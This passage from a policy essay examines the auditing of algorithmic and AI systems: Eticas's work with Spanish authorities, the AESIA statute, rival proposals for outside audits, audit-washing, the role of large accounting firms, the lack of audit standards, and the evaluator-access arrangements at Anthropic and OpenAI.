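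This voluntary score is a much weaker measure than the compulsory audit of every system that she called for in 2022. She presents it as a way to reward good practice while AI products and regulation are still immature, and hopes that regulators will later turn the best practices into requirements. A voluntary label might lead to compulsory audits in this way, but it could also give companies and governments a reason to consider the problem solved.

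### Earlier work for Spanish authorities

Much of the EDPB checklist comes from work that Eticas did in Spain. The AEPD based its guide to auditing data processing that involves AI, *Requisitos para Auditorías de Tratamientos que incluyan IA* (2021), on a study it commissioned from Eticas Research and Consulting, the group's business arm. The guide credits the study on its second page and names several expert groups that reviewed the text. The guide sets 25 objectives in five groups, from keeping an inventory of AI components to security. The EDPB checklist repeats them in the same order, and Galdon-Clavell built the model card, the search for moments of bias and the public report around them.

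Although the title means "requirements", the AEPD offers the list as a reference from which auditors select what suits the case. The list covers only data protection, not ethics or technical efficiency. The guide treats audits as one way an organisation can show that it complies with the GDPR. It is mainly for organisations that have to audit their own data processing, so Eticas's first contribution to official audit guidance in Spain did not make outside audits compulsory.

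In the leaflet paper, Galdon-Clavell also mentions earlier work for Spain's Labour Ministry without naming it. She probably means *Algorithmic information in the workplace* (Galdon-Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), a guide for employers from May 2022, written by a committee of five experts that she coordinated. The guide explains what companies must disclose when algorithms affect hiring, schedules, pay or dismissal. Individual workers have a right to information about fully automated decisions, and worker representatives also have a right to information about algorithms that only support a manager's decision.

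The committee illustrates this with a delivery platform that excludes riders more than one kilometre from the restaurant and ranks the rest by distance and recent availability at busy times, weighted equally. The company would have to disclose the variables, their weights and the rules for allocating orders, but not the source code. The committee also warns against token human involvement. If software picks the ten best applicants and a manager interviews only those ten, the rejection of everyone else still counts as an automated decision.

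The guide ends with a questionnaire that resembles the later leaflet, with questions on suppliers, variables, training data, error rates and effects on equality between women and men. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues answer "As a general rule, no" to the question of whether employers must carry out an algorithmic audit. Employers must still assess how algorithmic systems affect data protection, and must include algorithms in their reviews of workplace safety and equality where relevant. Four months later, in the interview with Renaissance Numérique, Galdon-Clavell asked lawmakers to create a general duty to audit.

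### AESIA and the Spanish bill

Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisor, AESIA, before the AI Act was final. Its statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (official gazette, BOE, 2023), lets it inspect AI systems and impose penalties as EU law provides. The agency can also create a voluntary certification scheme for private organisations. By August 2024, AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) described the corresponding task as voluntary evaluation schemes and codes of conduct instead.

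The statute gives AESIA stronger powers over public bodies. AESIA assesses the impact of the algorithms they use in decisions, with attention to bias, transparency and accountability. It can examine these systems on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether they may start or continue operating. On paper, this is closer to Galdon-Clavell's demand than anything the AI Act requires for most high-risk systems, because an outsider could stop a system before its launch. For private systems, AESIA could issue only non-binding opinions until the new AI rules entered into force.

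Two features of the statute weaken AESIA's power over public-sector systems. First, AESIA's president is also the government's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, so a government official heads the agency that would halt a government system, although the statute promises technical independence. Second, the statute contains no general duty to publish the results of these examinations. It leaves publication beyond what Spain's transparency law requires largely to the president's judgement.

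Under the AI Act, AESIA mainly supervises assessments that providers carry out themselves, and does not audit or approve most high-risk systems before they go on sale. AESIA's *Información Institucional* describes this role as inspection, verification and sanction, alongside advice to companies, public bodies and citizens. No dealings between AESIA and either Eticas or Galdon-Clavell are known, though there may have been some.

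Spain also needs a national law to divide supervision between its authorities and set penalties. The bill was still a preliminary draft when the AEPD (2026) gave its legal opinion on it, so its provisions may have changed since. Under that draft, AESIA would be the single point of contact for the AI Act and one of several market surveillance authorities, and would have a confidential channel for reporting breaches. A directorate in the digital ministry would approve and supervise notified bodies. The AEPD and regional data protection authorities would supervise certain systems, including some connected with crime, which could bring police tools such as VioGén under the AEPD.

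The AEPD also asked the government to name it in the bill as a notified body, because the AI Act makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities. It objected to letting the ministry's directorate supervise and penalise it in this role, because the agency is legally independent of the government.

The AEPD's most practical objection was to the government's calculation that the bill would cost nothing. That calculation relied partly on other authorities arranging for AESIA to help with technical work. The AEPD replied that such arrangements would compromise its independence and would not cover tasks such as handling complaints, recording incidents and withdrawing products. It estimated that it needed €3 million for a new AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts, plus €450,000 for duties added in the latest draft. Before most of the AI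 Act's high-risk duties had begun, it was already saying that it could not carry out its new functions without extra funds. Galdon-Clavell had made a similar complaint in 2022, when she said supervisors lacked the resources to enforce the GDPR.

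## The dispute over who should audit, 2023 to 2026

Supervisors that lack money and staff, as the AEPD says it does, cannot inspect many AI systems themselves. Several groups agree with Galdon-Clavell that a provider's own assessment is a poor substitute for inspection, but they disagree over who should check the provider's work, who should pay, and how much the public should see.

### Rival proposals for outside scrutiny

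In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, written for the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) ask the German government to press for outside audits of all high-risk systems before release. They also want repeat audits, a role for affected people, and a central register of results open to supervisors, affected people and, "where appropriate", the public. The proposal needs little new law, since the European Commission could order the pre-release audits under Article 43(6).

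Their case against internal control rests on harms that outsiders exposed. They cite journalists' work on Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. They also cite a US lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants, but they overstate this evidence. The court allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed as a group action but did not find that the software discriminated.

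Berendt and colleagues count academics, journalists, affected communities and accredited assessment bodies as third parties. Article 43(6) would involve only the accredited bodies, and the provider would pay them. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from the change.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two non-profits that carry out adversarial audits, distrust any auditor paid by the company it audits. In *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement on the Digital Services Act, they warn that auditors may try to please the platforms to keep their contracts. They want independent funding for third-party auditors and access to unredacted audit reports for approved researchers, but they don't ask the EU to abolish paid audits. Galdon-Clavell is more permissive, since she would accept a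 paid audit if the results were public.

Another option is to give researchers a right of access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator obtain data from very large platforms. The AI Act contains no such right. If it did, a university could examine a hiring tool without a contract with the provider, and Eticas might have been able to test VioGén's actual risk scores. But no one would have to use this right, so many systems would still go unexamined.

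Each of these proposals would bring work or money to organisations like the ones that make it. The same is true of Galdon-Clavell's.

### Paid auditors who propose repairs

Eticas does both kinds of audit. *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Galdon-Clavell and Magaard, describes a "deliberately hybrid" model in which the foundation turns the commercial arm's experience into free guides, research and community-led audits. This gives the foundation a steadier source of expertise than grants alone would, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because a group that hopes to win a company as a client has a reason to treat it gently or to investigate another company instead. There is no known case of Eticas doing so.

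A second conflict arises within the paid audits, because Galdon-Clavell's checklist has auditors monitor the fixes they propose. They are then partly judging their own advice, and reporting that a fix failed may mean admitting a mistake.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) object to audits that help with repairs for a different reason. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, they argue that auditors should report a safety failure even if the company fixes it before release. In their view, a company has already failed if it submits an unsafe system and expects the audit to catch the problems. A quiet repair hides that failure from the public and prevents other developers from learning what went wrong. The checklist is open to this criticism because its public report need not list the original faults.

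The best argument for cooperative audits is that they reveal things outsiders could hardly discover. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for identifying children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. Galdon-Clavell and Magaard report that its developers had tested five prediction targets and chosen the one the model predicted best, which was entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering one. The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, yet the system scored them every month.

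Access to the data also allowed Eticas to check the advertised performance. The developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was separated than to one who was not. This figure does not measure performance at the score that triggers an alert, where the model flagged 73% of the children who were separated.

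The system would also raise many false alarms. About three in every 1,000 children were separated, and the system was designed to flag the top 5% of scores. Among 1,000 children, it would therefore flag about 50, including about two of the three who were separated. The other 48 or so would be false alarms. A caseworker who heard only the figure of 0.94 would probably trust the alerts too much.

The evidence that cooperation leads to repairs is weaker. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it, and Galdon-Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone followed its recommendations. Eticas later carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The developers willingly shared code and data, but a team that adopted every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage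 in public procurement and no better access to funding.

Having someone other than the developer pay can reduce the conflict. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, which predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, and the full report is public. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the system's alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. But a separate payer can have its own reasons for secrecy. An institution that had funded the child-welfare system also prompted its audit, and the report stayed private. Galdon-Clavell and Magaard now want funders to secure publication by contract before an audit begins. Having a different auditor check the repairs would be a further safeguard.

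### Audit-washing

In 2022, Goodman and Tréhu warned in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company claim credit for a check that established little. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and readers could get the report only by signing a non-disclosure agreement.

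Publication would help in a case like HireVue's, but it gave nobody the power to make Facebook act on its audit. The company commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors showed their independence by publishing 89 pages of severe criticism. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would not make every change they called for.

A legal duty to commission audits does not necessarily solve this. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits and publish the results. Galdon-Clavell and Magaard write that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one, and that those that did reported acceptable results. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the law also gives auditors a reason to meet only its minimum rules on independence.

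Galdon-Clavell and Magaard criticise the New York law for testing overall selection ratios, which can hide unfair treatment of particular groups at particular stages. Galdon-Clavell's 2023 checklist suggests a similar ratio as a starting point, although she wanted auditors to investigate further. An inspector short of time could stop there and repeat the weakness of the New York law.

She answers the charge of audit-washing by calling for publication, backed by an authority or funder that can enforce it. She and Magaard point to medical research, where journal editors made public registration of trials a condition of publication in 2005. Among large, publicly funded cardiovascular trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards. This is better evidence than her 2022 comparison with seatbelts, because it concerns a rule about disclosure.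 But registration makes researchers commit to their outcome measures in advance and does not involve an outside audit. Other changes in research may also explain part of the fall.

Audit-washing is a stronger argument for strict audit rules than for internal control. A provider that assesses itself can also use the CE mark to reassure customers, even if no outsider has examined the system.

### The large accounting firms

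Mandatory audits could also go to the "Big Four" accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, predicted this outcome for the Digital Services Act. The EU's detailed rules for that Act allow the same firm to audit a platform's accounts and its compliance. Terzis and colleagues ask whether such a firm would hesitate to criticise a valuable client's algorithms.

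They also found that the rules give the platform the first say over the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who has comments on those benchmarks can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. Auditors may leave out elements they could not examine if they explain why, which lets them avoid difficult questions about effects on society. A large firm can subcontract the technical work to specialists, who then depend on it for future contracts. Eticas, a small specialist, could become dependent in this way.

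Terzis and colleagues made their forecast while the system was still new. The AI Act differs in that harmonised standards, not the individual provider, are meant to supply the criteria for an assessment. This limits a provider's influence over its own audit but does not remove industry's influence. Berendt and colleagues say large international companies dominate the committees that write the standards, while civil society groups often have only observer status.

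Galdon-Clavell and Magaard draw a more hopeful lesson from accounting, citing US securities law of the 1930s as proof that a legal requirement can create a profession. Terzis and colleagues regard the profession that law helped create as the danger. Both views can be correct, because a duty to audit creates demand that the largest firms are well placed to meet. Terzis and colleagues suggest using disclosure to limit the damage. The Digital Services Act's rules already require audit reports to include the contract and name the responsible staff. Regulators could also make auditors list the documents they requested but did not receive.

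### Missing standards

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that the few existing frameworks for AI audits differ in scope, measures and method. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same system, and a provider could choose the auditor with the easier test.

Manheim and colleagues doubt that a fixed standard would solve the problem. ChatGPT's underlying models changed and it gained image functions in less than a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have failed to cover much of what the product did. They propose a permanent standards board on which companies, regulators and the public would keep revising the rules for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an institution with more power over auditors. It could accredit them, withdraw their credentials and fine them for serious violations. It might also test an audit's quality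 by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

Manheim and colleagues also separate an audit's findings from the decision that follows. A financial audit may show that a company is insolvent, but the company has not failed the audit, because the auditor's job was to establish the facts. On this view, Galdon-Clavell's checklist can work without a pass mark. The pre-release audits she demands still need one, but a regulator could set it.

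Missing standards are a weak reason to postpone audits. Goodman and Tréhu recount that England began requiring financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, before auditors had an organised profession, uniform rules or set qualifications. Standards developed over several decades. The first AI audits under a similar requirement would probably be uneven in quality, and regulators would have to treat a clean report with caution.

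### What auditors can learn from outside

Galdon-Clavell and Magaard call the idea of AI as a black box "largely a myth". In their experience, evaluators need to study what happens to people more than they need access to a model's internal parameters. The argument works well for systems in use, because a record of who received benefits and who was wrongly refused can reveal harm that inspecting the code would not.

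Their own child-welfare audit shows the limits of this view, since Eticas learned about the rejected prediction targets and the missing age groups only because the ministry gave it access. They also describe Amnesty International's attempt to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases. Amnesty could not complete the audit because it was refused access. The same limit applies to audits before release, which have no outcomes to study.

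Apollo Research, which evaluates the most advanced models for AI companies, goes further. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model arrive too late. A company may already have used the model internally for months, and its safety can depend on staff procedures that no test of the model will reveal. Apollo has an interest in gaining more access, but its point about timing also applies to ordinary high-risk systems. An auditor who sees only a finished hiring tool may never learn which training data the developer discarded.

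### Costs and overlapping rules

Internal control saves providers the fee and delay of an outside audit. Providers may also have to comply with data protection and product safety law, and separate audits under each could examine the same documents. Manheim and colleagues warn that inconsistent national standards add to the duplication. One audit could serve several laws if regulators agreed on what it should cover. The Digital Omnibus already allows this in part for very large platforms.

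Galdon-Clavell and Magaard say small teams carried out all their audits on modest budgets. They give no prices and attribute the low cost partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new auditor would lack. They now want evaluations to be "proportionate to each system's power over people". This is more realistic than Galdon-Clavell's 2022 demand for an audit of every AI system. It also brings back a difficulty she saw in the AI Act's risk tiers, because someone has to decide which systems have enough power over people to need a full audit.

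### How many audits exist, and who pays for them

Galdon-Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published second-party and third-party audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The count comes from within the auditing field, as the Eticas Foundation published their paper and Galdon-Clavell discloses that she is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors.

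The total is hard to reproduce. The first five cases that Galdon-Clavell and Magaard describe include two unpublished Eticas audits, and three Indian studies tested commercial face and speech software rather than public systems. A group at a Chilean university has published summaries of assessments of more than a dozen systems, and adding Eticas's 13 lighter assessments would take the total above 20. By the strictest definition, Galdon-Clavell and Magaard put the number at roughly 10 to 15. Under any of these definitions, audits are rare compared with the number of systems. The count does not cover Europe, so it cannot show how often European systems are audited.

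The authors conclude that the shortage is at root "a funding problem", because auditors will develop the necessary skills once someone pays for the work. Every Eticas project they describe took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme funded it. But their other evidence shows that money is not enough. Amnesty had ample resources but lacked access, and two audits that funders paid for remained secret. Elsewhere they call the capacity of the state "the binding constraint".

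They propose that funders require independent evaluation and publication as conditions of their grants, and they say the same terms would work in public procurement. A European city buying software to screen benefit claims could require an audit and a public report in the contract, without waiting for the Commission to use Article 43(6). These terms would not cover systems that public bodies neither buy nor fund, such as most private hiring tools.

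### Access by agreement at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading AI companies gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026, but on terms that the companies themselves negotiated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and said METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI chose METR and three other organisations for a pilot described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Both companies can redact confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely,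 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and allowed METR to disclose the removal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, secured the right to explain the limits of its work. These are second-party audits, although Anthropic calls them third-party assessment, and they examine the risks of advanced models more than the hiring and welfare decisions that concern Galdon-Clavell. A legal duty could prevent a company from ending or narrowing access after an unwelcome report, and could let a regulator read the redacted evidence. It would not by itself make that evidence public, since even the Digital Services Act allows redactions.
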